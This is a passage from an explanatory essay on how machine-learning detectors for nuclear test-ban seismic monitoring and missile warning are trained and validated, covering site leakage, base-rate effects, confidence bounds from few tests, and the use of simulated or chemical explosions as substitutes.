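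Builders can expose such mistakes by choosing carefully which recordings to hold out for testing. If they divide the recordings at random, the same explosion can appear in both the training and test sets, recorded by different stations. Kharita and colleagues prevented this by checking that no event appeared in both sets. Their best networks correctly sorted more than 92 per cent of recordings into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as rockfalls, and noise. But dividing the data by event can still put one blast from a quarry, or one nuclear test from a mountain, in the training set and another from the same place in the test set. To find out whether a network has learned to recognise the site, builders have to hold out every explosion from that site.

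*Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026), a review, recommends leaving out one region at a time for this reason, and treats a mismatch between training and use as normal. *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* reports that networks trained in one region "typically do not generalize well to new areas". The usual remedy is to retrain the network on a catalogue from the new area. A test-ban monitor can't do that for a state's first secret test, because the site has no earlier explosions to train on.

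Kong and colleagues' data illustrate how few explosions can lie behind a large data set. All of theirs were chemical, fired in four parts of the western United States:

| Region | Explosions | Recordings of explosions | Recordings per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 5 | 149 | 30 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 4,394 | 209 |
| Mount St Helens, Washington | 23 | 1,652 | 72 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 2,307 | 56 |
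| Total | 90 | 8,502 | 94 |

To have enough examples, the researchers cut each explosion recording at 21 slightly different starting times, which gave them 178,059 explosion records, or almost 2,000 for each explosion. The network learns from these copies that the exact starting time doesn't matter, but the copies add no information about how explosions differ.

The mix of events differs too. Builders usually train on about as many explosions as earthquakes, while real nuclear tests are extremely rare. The review calls this kind of mismatch a prior shift. If the network's probabilities are accurate for equal numbers of each, the odds in real use are

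$$\frac{P(\text{explosion})}{P(\text{other})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $p$ is the network's output and $\pi$ is the base rate. With the rate of one test per 136,000 bulletin events between 2000 and 2024, an output of 0.99 means a chance of about one in 1,400 that the event was a nuclear test. Such an event might be worth an analyst's time, but the network's "99 per cent" would be badly misleading if someone passed it on to a government.

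### Networks trained on nuclear tests

An early attempt at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows why high accuracy may not be enough. In *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Magana-Zook trained a network on seismograms from a global catalogue of earthquakes and explosions. It classified 98 per cent of recordings correctly and recognised 97.46 per cent of those from explosions, missing about one in 39. He called labelling explosions as earthquakes "problematic" and said the network wasn't accurate enough to handle millions of recordings a day.

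He regarded false alarms as "mere annoyances". His figures imply that the network flagged about 1.4 per cent of earthquake recordings as explosions, if the test contained equal numbers of earthquake and explosion recordings. That would be 14,000 false flags per million earthquake recordings, too many for analysts to check by hand. They would need to combine stations or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold would make the network miss more explosions.

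Barama and Williams (2020), in *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors*, concentrated on nuclear tests. They compiled a list of underground explosions from declassified records and other catalogues and gathered recordings of them, including digitised paper records from the former Soviet Union. They used only P waves because nuclear explosions often produce no visible S wave. A ten-layer network classified the signals as earthquake, nuclear explosion or noise, and its accuracy on validation data soon passed 95 per cent.

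The 95 per cent accuracy is a poor guide to how many nuclear explosions the network recognised, unless the validation data were better balanced than the training set. The training set had 149,326 earthquake observations and only 3,523 nuclear ones. Leaving the noise class aside, a program that labelled every observation an earthquake would be right nearly 98 per cent of the time.

Because of the old Soviet records, the nuclear recordings may have come from old equipment more often than the earthquake recordings did. If so, the network could also have learned to recognise the equipment instead of the explosions. Holding out a test site wouldn't expose this if the recordings from that site were just as old.

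North Korea's tests are a better check, because modern digital stations recorded all six at a site that no other state had used. When the team completed the classifier in 2023, it held these recordings out of training. It also applied the network to chemical explosions in Nevada to see whether they could substitute for nuclear ones. The completed network again recognised over 95 per cent of the signals in the validation data, but that figure doesn't measure how well it did on the harder North Korean and Nevada data.

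The team had also found that weak signals made the network perform worse, so it excluded them from training. In the 2020 version, a P wave had to carry at least five times as much energy as the noise to be included. This is reasonable for training, but it means that the validation score measures performance on clear signals. The suspicious event near Lop Nor in 2020 would have been much harder to classify, since only one of NORSAR's stations recorded it well.

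Barama has since moved to Livermore and continued the work with Qingkai Kong, who led the study of chemical explosions. Their 2025 conference talk, *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, describes a network with one branch for the recording and another for measurements chosen by seismologists. The accompanying poster, *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, describes how they retrained the 2023 global network for stations 5 to 20 degrees away, or roughly 550 to 2,200 kilometres.

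The new training set had 25,170 earthquake recordings and 25,170 nuclear ones. To get that many nuclear recordings, the researchers used each one three times, with the P wave in a different position each time. This suggests about 8,400 different recordings, from a smaller number of tests. They held out another 1,044 nuclear recordings and 1,000 earthquake recordings from training.

Barama and Kong list the many repeated test locations as a limitation of the data, and say that they separated training from testing "by unique source location / test". That wording doesn't make fully clear whether they held out whole locations or single tests. Holding out whole locations would have prevented the network from benefiting from recognising a site, but holding out single tests would not, because neighbouring explosions would have remained in the training data. They report that the networks stayed reliable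 for new locations.

The accuracy was around 90 per cent. If that applies to the held-out set, the network misclassified about 200 of 2,044 recordings. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those were nuclear, so the miss rate for nuclear recordings could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 per cent. The earlier versions reached 95 per cent, but the lower result is probably more trustworthy because the classes were balanced and the split was stricter. Part of the drop may also come from the shorter distances, since Barama and Kong found that regional recordings vary more than distant ones and are slightly harder to classify.

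Combining stations should improve accuracy. If five stations were each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99 per cent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all five stations record the same explosion. If the network has trouble with explosions that are unusually deep for their yield, for instance, most of the stations could be wrong together.

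### Small events near North Korea's test site

Jemberie, a scientist at the US Air Force Technical Applications Center, which watches for foreign nuclear explosions, tried to build a classifier for small seismic events in north-east China, close to the North Korean test site. In *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, he turned each seismogram into an image showing how strong each frequency was at each moment. He then took VGG16, a 16-layer network that others had trained on photographs, and replaced its last layers with new ones that he trained on the seismic images. This method needs less data than training a whole network from scratch.

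In the 2025 results, the network identified 83 per cent of the events deeper than 5 kilometres but only 62 per cent of the shallower ones. If the shallow events were all explosions, it missed 38 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent a coin toss would miss.

Nobody knows how many of Jemberie's shallow events were explosions, because Jemberie assumed that everything deeper than 5 kilometres was an earthquake and everything shallower was an explosion. The first assumption is very safe, because nobody buries a bomb that deep. The second is doubtful near North Korea's test site at Punggye-ri. Kim, Park and colleagues map 100 small events that South Korea's weather agency reported around the site between September 2016 and December 2025. North Korea announced only two nuclear tests in those years, and seismologists have attributed other small events there to earthquakes or aftershocks.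 If a third of Jemberie's shallow events were earthquakes, a perfect detector would have scored only 67 per cent on them.

Jemberie also limited the classification to events below magnitude 4. This excludes all six of North Korea's tests, the smallest of which had a magnitude of 4.1. The limit makes sense for his purpose of identifying small future events, but it leaves the network without a confirmed nuclear example that small.

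Jemberie filled the gap with simulation. Half of the 3,800 shallow seismograms in the training set were real, and the other half were simulated using a three-dimensional model of the rock under the region. All 3,800 deep seismograms were real. A network trained this way can reduce its error by learning to recognize simulated seismograms, since all of them are labeled "explosion". Jemberie says that the simulation needs to include scattering, in which small irregularities in the rock break up the waves and add a long, ragged tail to the signal. Without scattering, the network may classify simulated seismograms as explosions just because their tails are clean. That would help explain why it did poorly on shallow events, if many of those in the test set were real.

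### What physical measurements add

One way to keep a network from relying on local peculiarities is to give it measurements that seismologists already know to be useful elsewhere. Kong and colleagues tested this with the P/S ratio by comparing a network that used only the recording, a small network that used only the P/S ratio from a single station, and a combination of the two.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen explosion a higher score than a randomly chosen earthquake. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the training and test recordings came from the same regions, the P/S ratio alone reached an AUC of 0.872. The recording alone reached 0.99, and adding the P/S ratio to it did not raise that figure.

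The ranking changed when the researchers trained on three regions and tested on the fourth. Both networks that used the recording did markedly worse, while the P/S ratio alone did only a little worse. The combination of the two did best in all four regions, though not as well as when it was tested on regions it had trained on. The earlier test, which split the data at random, had therefore not revealed how much worse the network does in a new region or how useful the P/S ratio is there. Adding the difference between two kinds of local magnitude, which helps separate shallow events from deep ones, had almost no effect.

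The researchers also used Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of a recording most influenced the network's classification. For nearby explosions, it was mainly the P wave, and for earthquakes it was the P and S waves and the time between them. This is reassuring, because seismologists use the same waves. But the important frequencies for earthquakes also fell with distance, while those for explosions didn't. Kong and colleagues suspect this is because the more distant earthquakes in the sample tended to be larger and so produced lower-frequency vibrations. If they are right, the network had partly learned a pattern specific to this sample of earthquakes.

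Barama and Kong had less success with this approach. Adding measurements made their network somewhat more robust, but the gains "have so far been incremental". One likely reason is that their measurements all came from the P wave, which the network already had as input, so it may have learned much of this information without them. They measured the wave's main frequency, whether the ground first moved up or down, how quickly the signal died away, and how far it rose above the noise in two frequency bands. They are now trying more frequency bands and the shape of the signal's tail.

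Srivastava (2026) also argues for building physics into these networks, saying that purely data-driven ones struggle outside their training regions. The argument seems good where the P/S ratio is available. But Kong and colleagues used only stations within 250 kilometres. When the IMS is complete, about 90 per cent of the world's land will be within 2,000 kilometres of one of its seismic stations, but only 10 per cent within 200. Monitors can often use data from other networks, though perhaps not near a site a state has chosen for secrecy.

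Arora and Le Bras (2022), in *Teleseismic Discrimination Using Deep Learning*, cite these coverage figures as their reason for using stations more than 2,000 kilometres from the event, where S waves are rarely detectable. Rayna Arora was a member of the CTBTO's youth group, and Ronan Le Bras worked at the CTBTO. They took their labels from the International Seismological Centre's bulletins for 1970 to 2018 and matched the number of earthquakes and explosions in each distance range so that the network couldn't use distance as a clue.

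Their network was right 89 per cent of the time on 90-second recordings, with an AUC of 0.95. It was about as accurate for magnitudes between 3.5 and 4.0, which they consider critical for monitoring the treaty. Accuracy was low below 3.5, but less than 1 per cent of their data came from events that small.

The researchers used 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. They don't mention keeping data from the same site or event together, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising familiar places. To check whether the network worked on something new, they tested it on rockbursts, which are sudden failures of highly stressed rock, often in mines. It classified 95.8 per cent of them as explosions, which they counted as a success because they regard the release of energy in a rockburst as similar to that in an explosion.

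In test-ban monitoring, each of those rockbursts would be a false alarm. Rockbursts and explosions are both shallow, and most earthquakes are deeper, so the network may have learned to recognise shallow events rather than explosions. Comparing explosions with earthquakes at the same depth would show whether it did.

### Chemical explosions and simulated ones

If there are too few nuclear tests to train on, builders can use chemical explosions, which will always be more numerous. According to *Was that explosion chemical or nuclear?* (Wong, 2023), a seismologist can probably locate an underground explosion anywhere in the world but may not be able to tell whether it was chemical or nuclear. This similarity makes chemical explosions promising substitutes for nuclear ones in training.

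In practice, the chemical shots differ from nuclear tests mainly in size. The shots in Kong and colleagues' data had magnitudes between 0.6 and 2.3. Even allowing for differences between magnitude scales, North Korea's smallest test made waves dozens of times larger than the largest of these shots. Larger explosions produce lower-frequency vibrations and are recorded from much further away, so the recordings differ for reasons unrelated to the type of explosive. A network trained on the small shots might still work on a small, secret nuclear test, which would be closer in size to those shots than the announced tests were.

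The location of the surrogate explosions also matters. The chemical explosions used to check the 2023 classifier were at the old Nevada test site, where the United States had carried out most of its nuclear tests. If the network classified them as explosions, it may have picked up on features that nuclear and chemical explosions share, or just on features of seismic signals from Nevada. The same test with chemical explosions from Wyoming or California would be easier to interpret.

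Even chemical examples of decoupled explosions are scarce, so Harding, Preston and Eliassi simulated 551 chemical explosions in many kinds of ground for *Exploring deep learning methods for characterizing near-source characteristics of buried explosions*. They trained networks to distinguish decoupled explosions, which are set off in a cavity, from tamped ones, which are packed tightly in rock. Each simulation produced many signals, and the researchers kept all the signals from each simulation together in either the training set or the test set.

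They then tested the networks on real recordings from explosions at a site called Blue Canyon Dome, and report that the networks passed. But the real explosions were all tamped, so a program that always answered "tamped" would also have passed. The test shows that the networks don't mistake real tamped explosions for ones hidden in a cavity. It provides no evidence that they would recognise a real hidden explosion, which is what a monitor would care about. The muffled blast that the United States set off in September 2026 could be used to test this.

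### Explosions hidden behind earthquakes

Another way to make up for missing examples is to alter real recordings. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos did this to find out whether an earthquake could hide an explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). Hardly any recordings contain both, and Carmichael said there were "too many unknowns" to simulate the rapid vibrations of a small explosion. His team scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to recordings of earthquakes from the same area.

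The detector in this study was not a neural network. It used waveform cross-correlation, as Kitov did around Lop Nor, with a known explosion as the template and several sensors at once. For one sensor, the measure of similarity is

$$c = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

where $w$ is the known recording and $x$ the new one. If $x$ is an exact copy of $w$, large or small, $c$ is 1. An earthquake adds motion that doesn't match $w$, so the bottom of the fraction grows while the top stays about the same. If the earthquake's waves are as strong as the explosion's, $c$ falls to about 0.7. If they are ten times as strong, it falls to about 0.1, and the explosion is hard to tell from chance.

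Without an earthquake, the detector found a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97 per cent of the time, but this fell to 37 per cent when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion. Overlapping signals had a similar effect on small earthquakes in a swarm, cutting detection from 92 to 16 per cent. Catalogues probably leave out many such events, so a detector trained on these catalogues would receive some of the missing events' signals labelled as noise.

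The result contradicts a 2012 report's conclusion that earthquakes could not hide explosions, but it doesn't show that a state could easily hide a useful nuclear test. An explosion of 1.7 tons is about 300 times smaller than the 500 tons at which the CTBTO claims to detect tests worldwide, and a larger explosion would need a larger earthquake to mask it. A state can't choose when an earthquake happens, though it could wait for a long run of aftershocks. Monitors also have other evidence, such as radioactive traces, so an earthquake is unlikely to hide an explosion completely, as the Seismological Society of America points out.

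For testing detectors, the method has a clear advantage over simulation because the earthquake and the explosion are both real recordings. The label is also certain, because the researchers added the explosion themselves. Builders of neural networks could use the same procedure to measure how the miss rate changes with yield and with the strength of the earthquake. The method's weak point is scaling. A real small explosion produces relatively more rapid vibrations than a scaled-down large one, so the more the researchers scale a recording down, the less realistic it becomes. The method is also still limited to explosions from Nevada.

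### Tests too small for seismometers

The treaty's ban also covers tests that no seismic network could identify. In a very low-yield test, scientists squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives, usually inside a strong steel vessel underground. What matters is whether the number of neutrons $N$ grows by itself:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha(t)\,N$$

A test is subcritical if $\alpha$ stays below zero, so that the chain reaction dies out. The United States and most other nuclear-armed states regard subcritical tests as legal, but in their view a test breaks the treaty if $\alpha$ rises above zero even for an instant and the reaction sustains itself. The United States accused Russia in 2019 of carrying out such supercritical tests, and said China might have done so too.

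de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose that inspectors measure the gamma rays coming through the vessel's wall, up to a year after a test. Each radioactive substance in the debris emits gamma rays of particular energies. The fission products reveal how many plutonium atoms split. For a fission product $i$, the number of atoms created for each atom of plutonium-239 is

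$$r_i = F_i\,\frac{Y/E_f}{m/M}$$

where $Y$ is the yield, $E_f$ is the energy from one fission, $m$ is the mass of plutonium-239, $M$ is the mass of one atom of it, and $F_i$ is the number of atoms of product $i$ that a fission makes on average. The top of the fraction is the number of fissions and the bottom is the number of plutonium atoms. A yield equal to one kilogram of TNT, from one kilogram of plutonium, splits only about one atom in 20 million.

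An inspector couldn't simply solve this for $Y$. Doubling both the yield and the plutonium leaves $r_i$ unchanged, and the state may not reveal how much plutonium it used. The vessel's wall also absorbs some gamma rays more than others, the fission products decay at different rates, and the plutonium contained some fission products before the test. The researchers therefore simulated 66 million combinations of these conditions and took 82 ratios between gamma-ray signals from each simulated measurement. They used these ratios to train a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

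The program correctly judged whether a yield was above or below one kilogram of TNT in more than 95 per cent of cases within 100 grams of that threshold. Its estimates of the yield itself were off by 12.4 per cent on average. These results are impressive for an explosion that would hardly shake the ground, but they come from simulated tests in which the debris lies evenly on the inside of a vessel of known steel and the detector stands 20 centimetres away. A real test might spread the debris unevenly or use a vessel of a different design, and the program could then be much less accurate.

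A correct yield also wouldn't show whether the test was legal, because the gamma rays contain no direct trace of whether $\alpha$ rose above zero. The researchers suggest that states might instead agree on a yield limit, which inspectors could check. Either way, inspectors would need the testing state's consent to get near the vessel.

Outside researchers working on this part of test-ban verification have no real examples to learn from, and neither do the builders of missile-warning systems, who must train them on simulated attacks. Here, though, real examples probably exist. The United States, Russia and China are thought to carry out subcritical tests, and any of them could measure the gamma rays from its own used vessels and compare them with the simulations. That would check the program only on legal tests, unless a state also released measurements from a test in which the chain reaction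 had sustained itself.

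## What six successes, or none, can prove

The IMS detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and both the P/S ratio and the moment tensor identified all six as explosions. A good detector would usually get six out of six, but a mediocre one could also do it by luck. A confidence bound gives the lowest success rate at which six out of six is still plausible.

### Bounds from a handful of tests

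Suppose a detector catches each test with probability $p$, and that catching one test makes it no more or less likely to catch the next. The chance of catching all six is then $p^6$. For $p=0.9$ that is 53 per cent, and for $p=0.5$ it is under 2 per cent. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

$$p^6 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61$$

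Six successes therefore support a detection rate of at least 61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, or a miss rate of at most 39 per cent. The 39 per cent is the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the record, not an estimate of how often the detector misses tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds gives a more pessimistic result than 95 per cent confidence would imply.

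For $n$ events without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate $m$ is

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no cases of a complication in more than 30 patients. Six events are too few for this approximation, which would give 50 per cent, so the exact formula is needed. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent takes 59 tests without a miss, and below 1 per cent takes 299. At the pace of North Korea's testing between 2006 and 2017, 59 tests would take more than a century.

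Six successes can't establish the CTBTO head's claim, in a statement republished by Kazakhstan's national data centre (KNDC), that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". But the CTBTO also has evidence from earthquakes, which can substitute for explosions when testing only whether the network detects a signal of a given strength.

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular way, which makes it possible to estimate how many the network misses. If $N$ is the number of events of magnitude $m_b$, then

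$$\log_{10}N = A - b\,m_b$$

where $A$ and $b$ are constants. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, found that the bulletin follows this line with $b\approx1.33$ down to a magnitude of about 3.9. Below that it lists fewer events than the line predicts, so some must be missing. In the formula for hard rock, magnitude 3.9 corresponds to a well-buried explosion of roughly 200 tons. This is far better evidence of the network's sensitivity than six tests can provide, although it is a worldwide average and says nothing about muffled explosions. It also can't show whether a classifier would recognise the event as an explosion. Only explosions can show that.

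The largest set of explosions with a published score is the 140 in the western United States, of which the moment-tensor method missed two. The observed miss rate is 1.4 per cent. To find the upper bound, one looks for the miss rate at which two or fewer misses would happen only one time in twenty:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{140}{i}m^i(1-m)^{140-i} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 0.044$$

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two misses. A bound of 4.4 per cent is much tighter than one of 39 per cent, but it assumes that the 140 explosions were independent trials and that the researchers hadn't fitted the method to those same explosions, though they may have.

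### Why six tests are fewer than six trials

The six North Korean tests are a fair trial of whether a method works across a range of yields, because the last made waves about a hundred times larger than the first. They are closer to a single trial of whether it works in different kinds of rock, because all six took place under the same mountain, probably at broadly similar depths. The IDC's coordinates place the two furthest apart only about four kilometres from each other.

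Suppose a method identifies every explosion at 70 per cent of the world's possible test sites and none at the others. If six states each tested once at a randomly chosen site, the method would identify all six explosions only 12 per cent of the time ($0.7^6$). If one state tested six times at a single randomly chosen site, the method would identify all six 70 per cent of the time. A perfect score on the six tests at Punggye-ri is therefore hardly any evidence that a method lacks this flaw.

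Survey statisticians have a rough correction for results that come in clusters. If $n$ results come in clusters of $k$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For North Korea both $n$ and $k$ are 6:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent tests | Lower bound on the detection rate |
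|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

The record doesn't reveal which row is right. Estimating the correlation between errors requires some errors, and a perfect score has none.

The same correction shows that a thousand recordings of a few explosions are worth far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Suppose 200 stations each recorded the same five explosions, and a neural network classified all 1,000 recordings correctly. If the recordings were independent, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.3 per cent. If recordings of the same explosion have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 recordings are worth only about ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. If the network always gets either all of an explosion's recordings right or all of them wrong, there are only five trials, and the bound is 45 per cent. Kong and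 colleagues' thousands of explosion recordings came from only four regions, and the number of regions matters most for judging how a network will do in a fifth.

A statistical bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguish this from uncertainty about whether a new case belongs to the population the sample came from. They were writing about software that controls aircraft and reactors, but a nuclear test at a new site raises the same uncertainty.

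Bayesian statistics can include a judgment about this. It starts from a prior, which is a spread of beliefs about the detection rate before the results come in, and updates it. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after $n$ successes in $n$ trials the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Six successes give an estimated detection rate of 7/8, or about 88 per cent. Counting the 140 American explosions, with 138 successes and two misses, as just as relevant as the Korean ones raises the estimate to 98 per cent. Giving each American explosion a tenth of the weight of a Korean one puts it at about 95 per cent. All three estimates depend on treating the explosions as independent.

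None of these answers comes from the data alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event has never happened, and recommends explicitly including what is already known in the prior. For seismic methods, that knowledge includes the physics of why explosions make weak S waves, which is a reason to expect a miss rate well below 39 per cent.

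### One test among 37,000 events

False alarms are much easier to measure, because earthquakes are plentiful. The moment-tensor method classified 98 per cent of 1,149 earthquakes correctly and flagged the other 2 per cent or so as explosions. With that many earthquakes, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is only about 2.8 per cent.

Graham and Le Bras count 666,465 events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin from 2000 to 2020, and Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 to the end of 2024. The difference is about 149,000 events in four years, or 37,000 a year. A classifier with these error rates, run on all of them, would raise about 740 false alarms a year, or two a day.

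Now suppose that one of the 37,000 events is a nuclear test. Let $s$ be the share of explosions that the classifier flags, $f$ the share of other events that it flags, and $\pi$ the base rate. The chance that a flagged event is the test is

$$P(\text{explosion}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.986\times\frac{1}{37{,}000}}{0.986\times\frac{1}{37{,}000}+0.02\times\frac{36{,}999}{37{,}000}} \approx \frac{1}{750}$$

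Raising $s$ to a perfect 100 per cent would barely change this. Halving $f$ would nearly double it.

In practice the classifier would see fewer events, because small ones are too faint for a moment tensor. The IDC also doesn't calculate one for every event. According to CTBTO's annual report, it is still developing the ability to do so, for events where a state requests expert analysis. The table shows what happens if only larger events get a tensor and the error rates stay the same:

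| Events classified | Number a year | False alarms a year | Chance that a flagged event is the one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the bulletin | 37,000 | 740 | 1 in 750 |
| Magnitude 3.5 and above | 24,000 | 480 | 1 in 490 |
| Magnitude 4 and above | 6,000 | 120 | 1 in 120 |

The second row uses the 35 per cent of events that Villagrán and colleagues found too small to screen. The third row is rougher because it uses a count from Paulino and Leonel's poster, *Analysis of Global Seismicity in 2024 and the Occurrence of Tsunamigenic Events*, which contains some inconsistent figures, including an implausible number of very large earthquakes. In that count, about five in six events were below magnitude 4. Both rows assume that the test is large enough to get a tensor. A test of magnitude 3 would raise no flag, and the 1.4 per cent miss rate wouldn't include it.

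One test a year is a generous assumption, because no state has announced a test since September 2017. *World Nears Record Nuclear Test Hiatus, Says CTBTO Head at Vienna Conference*, published in The Astana Times, reported in September 2025 that the gap was approaching a record. Any event that a detector flags as a test in a year without one is a false alarm.

A flag with a 1 in 750 chance of being right is no basis for accusing anyone, but it is useful for screening. The classifier would cut 37,000 events to about 740 and would probably keep the test among them. A second method that also flagged 2 per cent of earthquakes could cut the 740 to about 15, if its errors were independent of the first method's. They probably wouldn't be, since both methods may misclassify an unusually shallow earthquake. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software, where programs written by separate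 teams tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

### Quiet years and attacks that never came

False alarms are easy to count because nuclear tests are so rare. A monitor who assumed that none of a year's 37,000 events was a nuclear test would be wrong about very few, perhaps none. In attack warning, no event has ever been a real attack, so every alarm has been false.

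Suppose false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bound

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The rule of three applies again here. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the 95 per cent interval for a count of zero as 0 to 3. Forty years without a false alarm would therefore show that the rate was below 0.075 a year, or one in about 13 years. Showing that it was below one in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without a false alarm. The bound is weaker for a system that has had a false alarm, as the Soviet one did in 1983. One false alarm in forty years gives an upper limit of about 0.12 a year.

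Littlewood and Strigini give a Bayesian version for an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After $t_0$ years without a failure, the chance of lasting another $t$ years is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After forty years without a false alarm, the chance of another forty without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm within the next ten years is 20 per cent. To be much more confident than this, the observer needs good reasons for confidence before the forty years begin, such as an understanding of how the system works.

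Running many copies at once can shorten a test. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Copies help even less in attack warning, because satellites watching the same part of the Earth could all mistake the same glint of sunlight for a launch.

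Each of these bounds holds only while the system and its environment stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a system in a particular environment, and that nobody could reliably apply it to another. A peacetime record is weak evidence about false alarms in a war in which conventional missiles are flying and some sensors are damaged. They also warn that even an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failures would rule out. A learned detector changes whenever its builders retrain it, so frequent retraining could keep it from ever building a long record.

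Years without an attack provide no evidence about misses. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish failures per year, which suit a system in constant operation, from failures on demand, which suit a reactor's emergency shutdown system. False alarms are failures of the first kind and missed attacks are failures of the second. In forty such years, a false alarm could have occurred at any time, but there was no attack for the system to miss. With $n=0$ attacks, every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent fits the record equally well. The Bayesian formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$ gives a detection rate of one half, which comes entirely from the prior.

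Reactor engineers also need to know how a protection system will respond to demands they hope will never occur. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 30 million demands without a failure. Faster computers have made it feasible to simulate very large numbers of demands, but Littlewood and Strigini note that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy.

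For attack warning, let $c$ be the probability that the simulated attacks differ from a real one in some way that matters, and $m_{\text{sim}}$ the miss rate on simulated attacks. If the detector could miss anything that the simulation got wrong, then

$$P(\text{miss}) \le c + (1-c)\,m_{\text{sim}}$$

A million simulated attacks without a miss would put the simulated miss rate, $m_{\text{sim}}$, below about three in a million. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulation is wrong in an important way, the upper limit on the real miss rate is still about 10 per cent, and another million simulated attacks wouldn't lower it.

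## What attack-warning detectors can be checked against

Simulated attacks can't show how often a warning system would miss a real one, but builders need simulation for only some of the system's tasks. The system and its crew have to detect a missile launch, track the missile, work out what it carries, and judge whether a nuclear attack has begun. Real missiles provide plenty of data for some of these tasks and none for others.

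| Task | Real examples to test on | How the crew learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a launch | Thousands a year: test flights, space launches, conventional attacks | Announcements, other sensors, wreckage |
| Tracking the missile | The same launches | Where the missile lands |
| Identifying the payload | Thousands of conventional or dummy warheads, and a few live nuclear ones from before modern sensors | What happens on impact |
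| Judging that a nuclear attack is under way | No attacks, but many days without one and some false warnings | Raw sensor data, or waiting |

### Thousands of launches a year

American sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, according to Whiting's *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), a statement to the Senate by the general who heads that command. Russia's defence ministry reported detecting more than 1,300 launches between January and early October that year, according to TASS's *Космические войска обнаружили 1 300 пусков ракет в 2025 году* (2025). The Russian figure covers only ballistic missiles and space rockets. Whiting doesn't say which missiles he counted, but his total probably includes many short-range ones.

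Some launches provide near-perfect ground truth because the operator knows the time, place and planned path in advance. In a test on 5 November 2025, for example, the US Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental missile, from California (Chomsky, *Space Systems Command awards nine launches to strengthen U.S. missile warning*). The same is true of space rockets, whose exhaust looks much like a long-range missile's. Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and launches for the US Space Force, says the force's two launch units supported 144 launches in 2024.

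A detector also has to learn what isn't a missile. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the Space Force's missile-warning unit tracked thousands of launches and "tens of thousands of infrared events" in two years. Grim doesn't say what the events were, but infrared satellites also pick up large fires and explosions, so many of the events were probably not missiles.

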